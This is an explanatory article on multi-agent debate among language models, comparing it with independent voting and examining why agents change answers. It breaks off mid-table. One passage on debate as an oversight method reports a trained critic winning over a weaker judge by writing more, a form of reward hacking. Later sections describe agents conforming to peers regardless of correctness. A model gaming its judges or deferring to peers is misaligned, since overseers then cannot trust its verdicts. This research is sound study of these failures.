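# Multi-agent debate: how it improves reasoning and how it can amplify bias

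## What is multi-agent debate?

Multi-agent debate is a method for improving a language model's answers. Several copies of the model, called agents, answer the same question. In each round, every agent reads the others' answers and revises its own. After one or more rounds, the group settles on a single result. The method needs no extra training or access to the inside of the model, so anyone who can send text to a chatbot can run it. Its inventors hoped to reduce invented facts and faulty reasoning. However, agents that learn from one another can also lead one another into mistakes or reinforce a bias they all had at the start.

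### The procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) described what has become the standard version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. First, each agent receives the question separately. The agents are identical, but their answers differ because a language model picks each word or piece of a word at random from a range of likely candidates. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely candidate, so the agents write nearly the same thing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for collecting varied answers. Some current models don't let users set the temperature, including three of the seven that Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used to judge other models' answers in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

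Next, a program pastes the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the prompt only tells the agent to use the other solutions as additional information or advice, without indicating which of them is right. The program can repeat this step as often as the budget allows. Du and colleagues found that their agents almost always converged on the same answer. If agents still differ after the last round, the program usually chooses the group's answer by a vote over their final answers.

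In one of the paper's sample debates, agents evaluate 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12. The first agent answers −244 and shows no working. The second does the multiplications first, gets 4 + 138 + 24 − 288, and correctly answers −122. Suppose that a third agent joins them and works strictly from left to right, getting 27, then 162, and eventually 1,944. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie. In the first round, each agent reads the other two answers. The first agent follows the second agent's working and changes its answer to −122, as it did in the published debate. The second keeps its answer. The third accepts that multiplication comes first but subtracts 166 from 288 instead of 288 from 166, and answers 122. In the second round, it reads two answers of −122 with the steps written out and corrects the sign, so all three agree.

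Debate can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In another sample debate, someone reports a concert audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. One agent solves 1.2x = 48 and correctly answers 40. The other takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. After the exchange, the first agent calls the other solution incorrect but copies its calculation, and both agents finish with 38, rounding down from 38.4. A change from a wrong answer to a right one is a correction, and the reverse is a harmful change. Debate improves on the first answers only if corrections outnumber harmful changes.

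### The motive and the 2023 results

Du and colleagues took inspiration from *The Society of Mind*, a book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that explains intelligence as the joint work of many simpler processes. They illustrate their approach with an exam question about the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. A student may notice the right angle and halve 3 × 4, or may use the law of cosines to find an angle and then the area. If both methods give 6, the student has more reason to trust the answer. If the results differ, the student knows to look for a mistake. Debate is meant to provide the same benefit using several copies of a model. The analogy is a little generous because the student uses two different methods, and the copies may not.

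The experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, mostly with three agents and two rounds. They compared debate to a single agent, a single agent that criticized and revised its own answer ("reflection"), and, on some tasks, a majority vote among agents that did not communicate.

| Task | Single agent | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
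| Grade-school math problems, GSM8K (% correct) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Choice of chess move (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists (% of facts) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU (% correct) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (% valid) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task and beat the vote by almost 13 points on arithmetic. The other margins are less certain because most tasks had only 100 questions, and on GSM8K the four-point lead over the vote is about as large as the reported uncertainty in each score. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three tasks, saying that individual answers are hard to compare. This is true of biographies but hardly of MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. Debate also generated at least twice as many answers as the three-agent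 vote, an advantage that later comparisons with voting try to remove.

In several debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with the number of agents, and with the number of rounds up to about four. Prompts that made agents keep their own answers for longer slowed convergence but led to better final answers. Giving the agents different professions raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. A debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard solved 17 of 20 math problems, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11, though 20 problems is a very small sample.

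Reflection performed poorly on some tasks, lowering the single agent's score on MMLU by six points. Liang, He and colleagues (2024) argued in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, first released in 2023, that once a model is confident in an answer, even a wrong one, it cannot produce new ideas by reflecting alone. They called this Degeneration-of-Thought and suggested three causes: distorted ideas picked up in training, resistance to change, and the lack of outside feedback. Their example is the question of how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4, because dividing the circumferences gives 3 and the trip around the larger circle adds another turn. When asked to reflect, GPT-3.5-Turbo checked its formula, found no error and repeated its answer of 3. In a debate, an opposing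 agent pointed out the missing turn.

The design differs from that of Du and colleagues. One debater argues for an answer, the prompt tells the other to disagree, and a third copy acts as judge, ending the debate and choosing the answer. On 200 trick questions of this kind, Liang and colleagues report 26.0% correct for GPT-3.5-Turbo alone, 27.5% with reflection, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% alone. The gain over reflection supports their diagnosis. The gain over the vote is harder to interpret because they give a temperature of 0 for their experiments, and voting among near-identical answers changes little.

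Multi-agent debate with a judge is easily confused with an older proposal that is also called debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two agents to argue against each other while a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. This is a method of oversight for cases where the judge knows less than the debaters. It relies on the hope that following an argument is easier than finding the answer unaided, and it succeeds if the judge reaches the correct verdict. In multi-agent debate, the participants are usually equals, nobody has to win, and success means the group reaches a correct answer. The evidence for the two methods is also separate. Two recent studies tested debate before a less capable judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026)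 had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue before people without expertise in the subject, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results were mixed when weaker models judged. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to argue both for and against its own solutions to math problems before a weaker judge. This slowed the model's drift toward answers that scored well with the judge without being right, but only after the researchers capped the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs, the critic had won nearly every time by writing more.

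### Three meanings of bias

This literature uses "bias" for three different things, one of which is a judge's tendency to favor long arguments. Liang and colleagues use it for a systematic reasoning error that pulls models toward one particular wrong answer. The circle problem is an example, as is their translation test, where a Chinese sentence about destroying an enemy division can lead models to write that someone ate it. On that test, human raters found such errors in 29.0% of outputs after reflection and 24.8% after debate. These errors are comparatively easy to study because outputs can be checked against a correct answer.

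Social bias is prejudice about people based on their sex, religion, origin or another group they belong to. Often there is no correct answer to check a model against. If a model has to choose between a man and a woman who are equally suitable for a job, picking the man is not a factual error, and the prejudice may become visible only over many such choices.

Judging bias is a preference for features of an answer that have nothing to do with its quality. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that model judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse, and that the order of presentation also affected their verdicts. Having judges debate each other does not necessarily remove the bias. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) shows a debate whose final verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Order affects newer judges less. In Lukassen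 and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for language-model judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. But emotional tone sways the new judges as much as it did the old ones, and they now mark down good answers for being padded.

The categories can overlap. In one test from the same study, the judge is told that the assistant that wrote an answer is a refugee or a Muslim. A judge that changed its verdict for that reason would show both social bias and judging bias. Any of the three types becomes a shared bias when the agents all have it before the debate starts.

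### The independent vote

The natural alternative to debate is an independent vote, also known as self-consistency or majority voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many answers from one model, each with its own chain of reasoning, and took the most common final answer. With 40 samples at a temperature of 0.7, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B gained only about three points, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

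The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied majorities choosing between a right and a wrong option. Suppose that five agents answer independently and that each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346, because there are ten ways to choose the three. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.259, and all five with probability 0.6⁵, or 0.078. The total is 0.683, higher than the 0.6 for a single agent. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability only 0.317. As more agents vote, the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

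When more than two answers are possible, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a vote over many samples settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, so a model that is right only 30% of the time can still produce the right result if it gives each wrong answer less often than that. If it gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, more samples make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

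Whether voting helps therefore depends on the model's chance of being right on each question, which an average can hide. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on half of a set of two-option questions and 0.3 on the other half. Its average is 0.6, the favorable case above. But a vote of five raises accuracy on the easy half to 0.991 and lowers it on the hard half to 0.163, so overall accuracy falls to 0.577. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured something similar on 198 graduate-level science questions. Moving from one sample to a vote of 64 lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it rose a lot on a few questions. Both are small models without special training in reasoning, and the questions are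 hard for them, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for stronger systems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote without speaking to each other still share evidence, concepts and methods, and when these mislead one person they tend to mislead the rest. Copies of a single model share far more than any jury does. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that highly correlated answers can leave a vote little room for improvement. Debate deliberately makes answers more dependent, since from the first round onward each agent responds partly to the others. But it also uses the reasoning behind each answer, which a vote discards.

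## Does debate beat an independent vote?

In most controlled comparisons, where debate and voting can generate the same number of answers, voting does as well as debate or better, although nearly all the evidence comes from small or older models. Debate tends to beat a single answer from the same model, but researchers dispute how much of that gain comes from the exchange between agents and how much comes from having several attempts.

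In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first strong case against debate. They objected that Du and colleagues had compared debate with a vote among three answers, while three agents debating for two rounds write nine. They repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same GPT-3.5 model and prompts, but used all 1,319 test questions instead of 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and a vote among three, 82.5%. After one round of debate, when the agents had written six answers, accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 85.3% for a vote among six. After the second round, it was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a vote among nine.

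The second round therefore required three more answers without improving accuracy, while adding three more independent answers to the vote raised its accuracy by almost three points. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is really another way of finding the answer on which a model's outputs agree. A vote counts the answers, whereas debating agents read them and settle on one themselves, which was less accurate on this test.

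### What counts as an equal budget

Counting answers leaves out the cost of reading. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they have to process what they read as well as what they write. In a debate, that includes the other agents' answers in every round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as one debate. If K agents each answer T times and see only the others' latest answers, the number is

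KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of an independent sample's tokens that belong to the answer and not to the prompt. The first term counts the answers. The second counts the reading, because in each of the T − 1 rounds, every agent reads K − 1 answers. Suppose that three agents answer three times each, as in Huang and colleagues' test, and that the question takes up 100 tokens and each answer 300. Then r is 0.75, the first term is 9, and the second is 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.75, which is also 9. The debate uses as many tokens as 18 independent samples, so a comparison with nine is generous to debate if all tokens cost the same.

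A debate and a vote don't always need exactly equal compute for a fair comparison. If the vote wins with less, debate has no advantage at that level of compute. But a win for debate proves little unless the vote used at least as much compute, and in the 2023 comparisons between a debate and a three-answer vote, the vote used less.

### Voting on the debaters' own first answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote that always used less compute. Five copies of a model answered a question, and the first vote was taken among these answers. The copies then debated and voted again, so any difference between the two votes must come from the debate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven benchmarks, with two rounds of debate.

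| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: one agent | Debate | Vote | Llama3.1-8B: one agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine, MMLU | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic, MMLU | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Likely continuation of a text, HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
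| Everyday knowledge, CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Better of two chatbot replies, HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

On average, voting beat debate by about three points for both models. Longer debates did worse. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 70.5%, less than a single agent, and Llama averaged 67.6%. Letting each agent see only some of the others gave similar averages to ordinary debate. Having one central agent merge all the answers was worse than using a single agent. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, Choi and colleagues found that voting still accounted for most of the improvement. To explain the pattern, they prove that, in a simplified model of debate, the exchange doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer.

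Qwen's lower average with debate comes almost entirely from the two math benchmarks, especially arithmetic, where it scored 76% with debate and 99% with a vote. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with a vote, while Llama still does better with a vote, by 69.7% to 67.2%. In Du and colleagues' experiments, however, debate beat a vote on arithmetic by almost 13 points with GPT-3.5, so whether debate helps with arithmetic seems to depend heavily on the model or the details of the setup.

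### Nine answers with and without an exchange

The largest test, reported in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), gives both methods the same number of answers. It includes more than 5,500 debates and control runs with 23 open models from eleven developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Some runs also tested personas and teams of different models. In the basic comparison, three copies of a model debate for two rounds, producing nine answers in total. The control is a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, with the same questions and range of temperatures. Each task had 100 questions, except the biography task, which covered 40 people.

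| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (% correct) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies (% of checkable claims) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat the single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Most models were already near 100% on arithmetic. The differences between debate and the vote were indistinguishable from zero on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and the vote won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The gap for biographies is larger but harder to interpret. Biographies can't be put to a vote, so Ferreira and colleagues scored the pooled claims from all nine independent texts, whereas the debate score pools only three texts. The debates generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes, but they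 used 3.4 times as many when counting everything the agents read, and they took 1.6 times as long to run.

Debate did improve on the agents' first answers. Counting each agent's attempt at each question as one case, agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, so they didn't ignore good arguments. But six extra independent answers brought about as much improvement, without the agents having to read each other's answers.

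Another experiment varied the length of the debate, using ten teams of three different models. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% with a vote before any exchange to 87.2% after one round, then stayed flat at 87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0% after two, three and four rounds. On CommonsenseQA, it rose from 79.2% to 81.0% in the first round and then fell to 78.6%. The team of only weak models gained the most from the first exchange, going from 61.5% to 74.2%, but later lost some of that gain. Nearly all the benefit of debate therefore comes from the first exchange. The experiment can't show that this exchange is worth the extra answers it requires, because the initial vote uses only three answers and each round adds three more.

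Two technical faults nearly led the researchers to the wrong conclusions. Some models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, and their debate transcripts overflowed the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. This left agents no room to answer, and the scoring program counted the blanks as errors. In the affected comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers enlarged the windows and by 0.06 points afterward.

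The other fault favored debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate at first scored 3.2 points higher than the vote. The software had capped the reasoning of eight models at 4,096 tokens, which cut off many independent samples before they reached an answer. The cap hurt debate less because agents could build on answers that others had finished. With the cap raised to 40,960 tokens, the averages were 49.1% for one agent, 54.3% for debate and 54.9% for the vote. The same fault may have affected some results on MMLU-Pro, another hard benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% alone and 76% in a debate but only 61% in a vote among nine, and a vote should rarely do that much worse than a single sample. Even so, across all 23 models on that benchmark, voting averaged 62.8% and debate 60.8%.

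### Reading uses up room for reasoning

The overflowing transcripts are an extreme case of a more general trade-off. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied debates in which each agent's window has to hold both what it reads and what it writes. If the window is W tokens long, the question takes up q tokens, each of the other n − 1 agents' answers takes up m, and fixed instructions take up c, then the room left for reasoning is

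g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

The calculation for GSM8K uses 128 tokens for the question, 320 for each answer and 64 for overhead. With a window of 2,000 tokens, an agent in an independent vote has 1,808 tokens for its reasoning. In a five-agent debate, each agent also has to read the other four agents' answers, which leaves 528 tokens. Adding a sixth agent leaves 208.

To measure how having less room to answer affects accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues capped the length of a single agent's answers. Accuracy drops abruptly as the cap tightens, because a solution cut off before the final step is usually useless. Qwen2.5-7B levels off at 87.4% on GSM8K and reaches half of that at about 256 tokens, close to the length of its typical solution. According to the fitted curve, reducing each agent's room from 528 tokens to 208, as adding a sixth agent does, lowers its accuracy from about 87% to about 17%.

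Debate could still win if reading the other answers made each agent a better reasoner. In their model, this requires

Δp × φ(g) > p × (φ(v) − φ(g))

Here p is an agent's accuracy with unlimited room, and Δp is the increase from reading. The function φ gives the fraction of that accuracy an agent can reach in a given amount of room, and v is the room it would have in a vote. The left side is the accuracy gained from reading, and the right side is the accuracy lost. With five agents in the example above, the loss is only about 0.6 points, so a small gain would outweigh it, but with six agents no possible gain would outweigh the loss.

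They then directly measured the effect of reading another agent's answer, giving agents the same 2,048 tokens for reasoning with or without it. Reading lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro, but raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3 and 4.1 points. So some models do benefit from other agents' answers. But the group improves less than its individual agents if the agents also become more alike, since a vote works best when their mistakes differ.

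The main experiment covered five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four tasks, seven window sizes from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight agents, for a total of 980 settings. The agents exchanged answers once. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. Voting was significantly better in 57%, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the rest showed no significant difference. In the smallest window, voting led by 42 points on average, or by 13.7 excluding the settings where debaters had only the minimum of 64 tokens. The gap fell below one point by about 6,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it remained indistinguishable from zero up to 32,000 tokens.

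The 93% therefore depends partly on the choice of small context windows, and most current models can read far more than 6,500 tokens. But the trade-off returns when the models also write far more. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests with three agents and 40,960 tokens of reasoning each, the prompts for the final answers reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, close to the limit of 131,072. When the context window has plenty of room, the theory predicts roughly a tie unless reading itself makes the agents more accurate.

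### A result in the opposite direction

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, gave each agent its own context and found that debate slightly outperformed voting. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and varied the number of agents, samples and rounds, using up to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, the best vote (ten samples) 68.7%, and the best debate (four agents giving two answers each) 70.0%.

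A related method, called mixture of agents, did better still. Several copies of a model write answers, a second layer of copies reads them all and writes improved versions, and so on until a final copy produces one answer. The copies don't keep a record of the whole conversation, so their prompts don't grow with each layer as they do in a debate. With five copies and four layers, this method reached 71.4%. Both methods let the model read other answers, so the result is evidence for exchanging answers in general, though not for debate in particular.

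Debate scores 1.3 points higher than voting, and the margin of error on each score is about 3 points. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the pattern holds across neighboring configurations, a second benchmark and a smaller model. But they report the best of several configurations on the same questions, which favors debate because it has more settings to try: the number of agents and the number of rounds, rather than just the number of samples.

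Their measure of computing time also favors debate more than a token count would. They estimate it from the number of operations and how often the hardware has to load the model's weights. A model can read a long prompt in a single pass, but it writes one token at a time, and the hardware has to load the weights again for each one. Reading other agents' answers therefore adds relatively little time. This measure is sensible for someone who runs a model on their own machines, but it allows debate many more tokens within a "comparable budget" than a test that counts all tokens equally.

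Their findings on the practical details resemble those of the skeptics. Accuracy rose with up to four agents and then declined, and further rounds either lowered it or made no noticeable difference in the main experiment. They recommend a vote when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer. Model size mattered more than any of these choices. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 53% accuracy under every method they tried, more than 11 points behind a single answer from the 70B model.

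Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted all tokens in a test on the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions for two rounds. The debates scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% and used about 14,000. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favor of voting to 3.5 points in favor of debate, which includes the advantage for debate that Wunderlich and colleagues found. The two studies have different methods ahead, but neither result is precise enough to rule out the other.

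The two methods differed more clearly in how often all five agents gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 16.4% of the questions after debate and on 2.4% when the agents answered independently. Even if the methods were equally accurate, a user could learn more from the vote, because a split among the answers is a sign that the result may be wrong, and debate tends to remove such splits.

*PACE* also audits nine published studies of debate and other multi-agent systems, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Wunderlich and colleagues. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single answer, it did not beat a vote. On average, the systems scored 4.2 points below a vote or another alternative with a controlled budget, and the average was negative in every study except Wunderlich and colleagues'. But six of the nine studies set out to examine multi-agent methods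 skeptically, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often exchange helps across the field.

### When exchange could add information

In theory, there is reason to doubt that identical agents can learn much from one another. If they all receive only the same question, their messages contain no evidence about the answer that isn't already in the question and the model, so a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from them. Real models are imperfect reasoners and may still benefit from the extra computation in a debate, but independent samples also provide extra computation. Experiments are needed to determine which method makes better use of it.

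The comparison changes if agents hold different evidence, or if an outside tool can check their proposed answers. Combining models that make different mistakes could also help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the case of different evidence with a puzzle in which five agents choose among four candidates. Every agent sees the same four facts, which favor the wrong candidate, plus two of six further facts that favor the right one. To solve the puzzle, the agents have to share facts that others lack.

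Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly failed to share what they knew, and every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of the puzzles. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Debating agents with partial facts chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is better than a vote among five agents with the same partial facts (7.7%) but worse than guessing (25%). Agents that received messages from unrelated puzzles did better than the debating agents, at 24.8%, probably because irrelevant messages didn't push them toward the popular wrong candidate. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model would share more, though it might.

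### Debating only some questions

Even where debate has no advantage on average, it might help with particular questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tried to identify such questions in advance. They compared a single answer, a vote among three answers and a debate between two agents with a moderator, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question. On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% with a single answer, 40.3% with a vote and 43.7% with debate. Ministral 3 8B scored 48.3%, 49.0% and 47.0%. Debate used much more of its token limit than the vote did, so Llama's small gain may not come from debate itself. On GSM8K, Llama scored 83.3% with a vote and 60.7% with debate.

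On MuSiQue, Llama with debate got 47 questions right that the vote had got wrong, but got 37 wrong that the vote had got right, for a net gain of about three points. A program that always picked whichever method gave the correct answer would score about 14 points more than the best single method for each model. That figure overstates the achievable gain because some of the differences between methods are due to chance. Running the same vote a second time would also correct some wrong answers.

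Disagreement among the votes only partly predicts when debate will help. When all three of Llama's votes differed, debate corrected the result on 16 questions and spoiled it on 2. When the vote was two to one, it corrected 14 and spoiled 17. When all three agreed, it corrected 17 and spoiled 18. A program that starts a debate only after a three-way split avoids most of the damage but misses 31 of the 47 questions (66%) that debate would have corrected. The paper's abstract describes this 66% as cases of a unanimous wrong vote, but in its table only 17 of the 47 (36%) were unanimous.

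Following this rule raised accuracy by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 points for Ministral compared with using the single best method for every question. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. Programs trained to predict when debate would help, based on the votes and the lengths of the texts, did no better. The researchers also asked Llama to criticize its own unanimous answers, hoping that it would change only the wrong ones. It changed all 127, perhaps because of how the request was worded. For now, the best argument for selective debate is that it saves money, since the rule calls for debate on only 25% to 31% of the questions with no measurable loss of accuracy.

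### Evidence on frontier models

Almost no matched comparisons of debate and voting use the leading models of 2026. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Choi and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion. Wunderlich and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 and left out models trained for long reasoning. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, but had it argue before human judges, which is a different task.

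Ferreira and colleagues give two reasons for using small models. Frontier models already score close to 100% on many standard benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve, and thousands of control runs on them would be expensive. The expense is a real obstacle, but researchers could avoid near-perfect scores by using harder problems that still have checkable answers.

Existing results only weakly suggest what such a test would find. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in Ferreira and colleagues' pool, scored 84% with debate and 83% with a vote on MMLU, and 89% with either on CommonsenseQA. Stronger models may be better at recognizing a sound argument, which would make debate more valuable, but they also make fewer mistakes for the others to correct.

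## What makes an agent change its answer?

An agent in a debate can change its answer for three main reasons: it reconsiders its own answer, it goes along with the other agents, or their reasoning persuades it. Readers can rarely tell from the transcript which happened, because an agent that writes that it agrees with the others might have changed its answer anyway. Experiments that separate the three show that GPT-4o often changes its answer simply because a program asks it to reconsider. Agents also tend to follow a majority whether or not it is right, and a false but specific argument misleads them more often than a wrong answer given without an argument.

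Conformity means adopting an answer because other agents hold it, not because of the reasons they give. Sycophancy originally meant a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, but researchers now also use the word for an agent's deference to other agents. Nobody can directly observe why a model changed its answer, so each study defines these terms by what an agent does under certain conditions. These definitions differ, so two studies that report a rate of conformity may be counting different behaviors.

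### Separating the three reasons

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o. Even at a temperature of 0, the copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. The researchers had complete data for 1,040 of these, or 5,200 individual answers.

Each agent then answered again under three conditions. In the first, the agent saw the question, its own previous answer and a request to reconsider. The second added the other four agents' answers, and the third also added their reasoning. The conditions ran in parallel from the same first answer, so nothing carried over between them.

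Agents changed 37.0% of their answers with no peers present, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Crediting every change in a full debate to the discussion would therefore greatly overestimate the discussion's influence.

Suppose an agent first answers C and the others answer B, B, C and D. If it repeats C when asked again alone but switches to B after seeing the others' answers, Hao and colleagues count this as strict conformity. If it also drops C when alone, they count it as second thoughts. If it keeps C both alone and after seeing the answers, and switches to B only after reading the reasoning, they put it in a third category. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the agent was alone, 960 (29.3%) met the definition of strict conformity.

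| What the agent saw when it changed | Changes | Corrections | Harmful changes | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own previous answer | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Second thoughts produced the best ratio of corrections to harmful changes, while the changes that required reasoning did slightly more harm than good. But the rows aren't directly comparable. An answer reaches the second row only if it didn't change under the first condition, and the third only if it didn't change under the first two, so the easiest mistakes may already have been corrected.

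The 29.3% may also include some changes that peers didn't cause. GPT-4o can give different answers to the same prompt. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, it did so in 22.4% of pairs of identical first requests. An agent that repeated its answer when alone might have changed it on another try, and the new answer might have matched a peer's by chance. But the definition also misses any conformity among agents that changed their answers when alone.

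The wording of the request also affects how often an agent changes its answer. On GPQA Diamond, asking GPT-4o to "answer this question again" changed 8.8% of its answers, while asking it to "reconsider" changed 16.7%. Some changes are therefore a response to the hint that the first answer might be wrong.

Other models behave very differently. When asked to reconsider alone on MMLU-Pro questions where its copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing the other copies' answers lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 47.8%. Among the strict-conformity cases, corrections were at least as common as harmful changes in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but only the main GPT-4o test had enough data to rule out an even split.

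### Why the group's accuracy stayed the same

A vote over GPT-4o's first answers was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions. This rose to 77.35% both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the other agents' answers and reasoning corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

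Individual agents were more accurate after the full exchange, averaging 45.9% on the disputed questions, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But if three of five agents already have the right answer, a fourth that joins them raises the average without changing the vote. Group accuracy was the same with both methods, although the full exchange used 57% more tokens per question (7,019 versus 4,469).

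Debate therefore has a second, cheaper rival besides the independent vote, which is to let each agent reconsider alone.

### The number of peers who are right

Copying a peer can correct a mistake only if some peer has the right answer. Among the GPT-4o agents that were wrong and stuck to their answer when alone, 49.2% had no such peer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right.

To measure how much peers' answers influence an agent, Hao and colleagues chose 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and hadn't changed it on its own. They wrote the answers of its four peers, with no reasoning included, and varied how many were correct.

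| Correct peers | Agent's accuracy afterward |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
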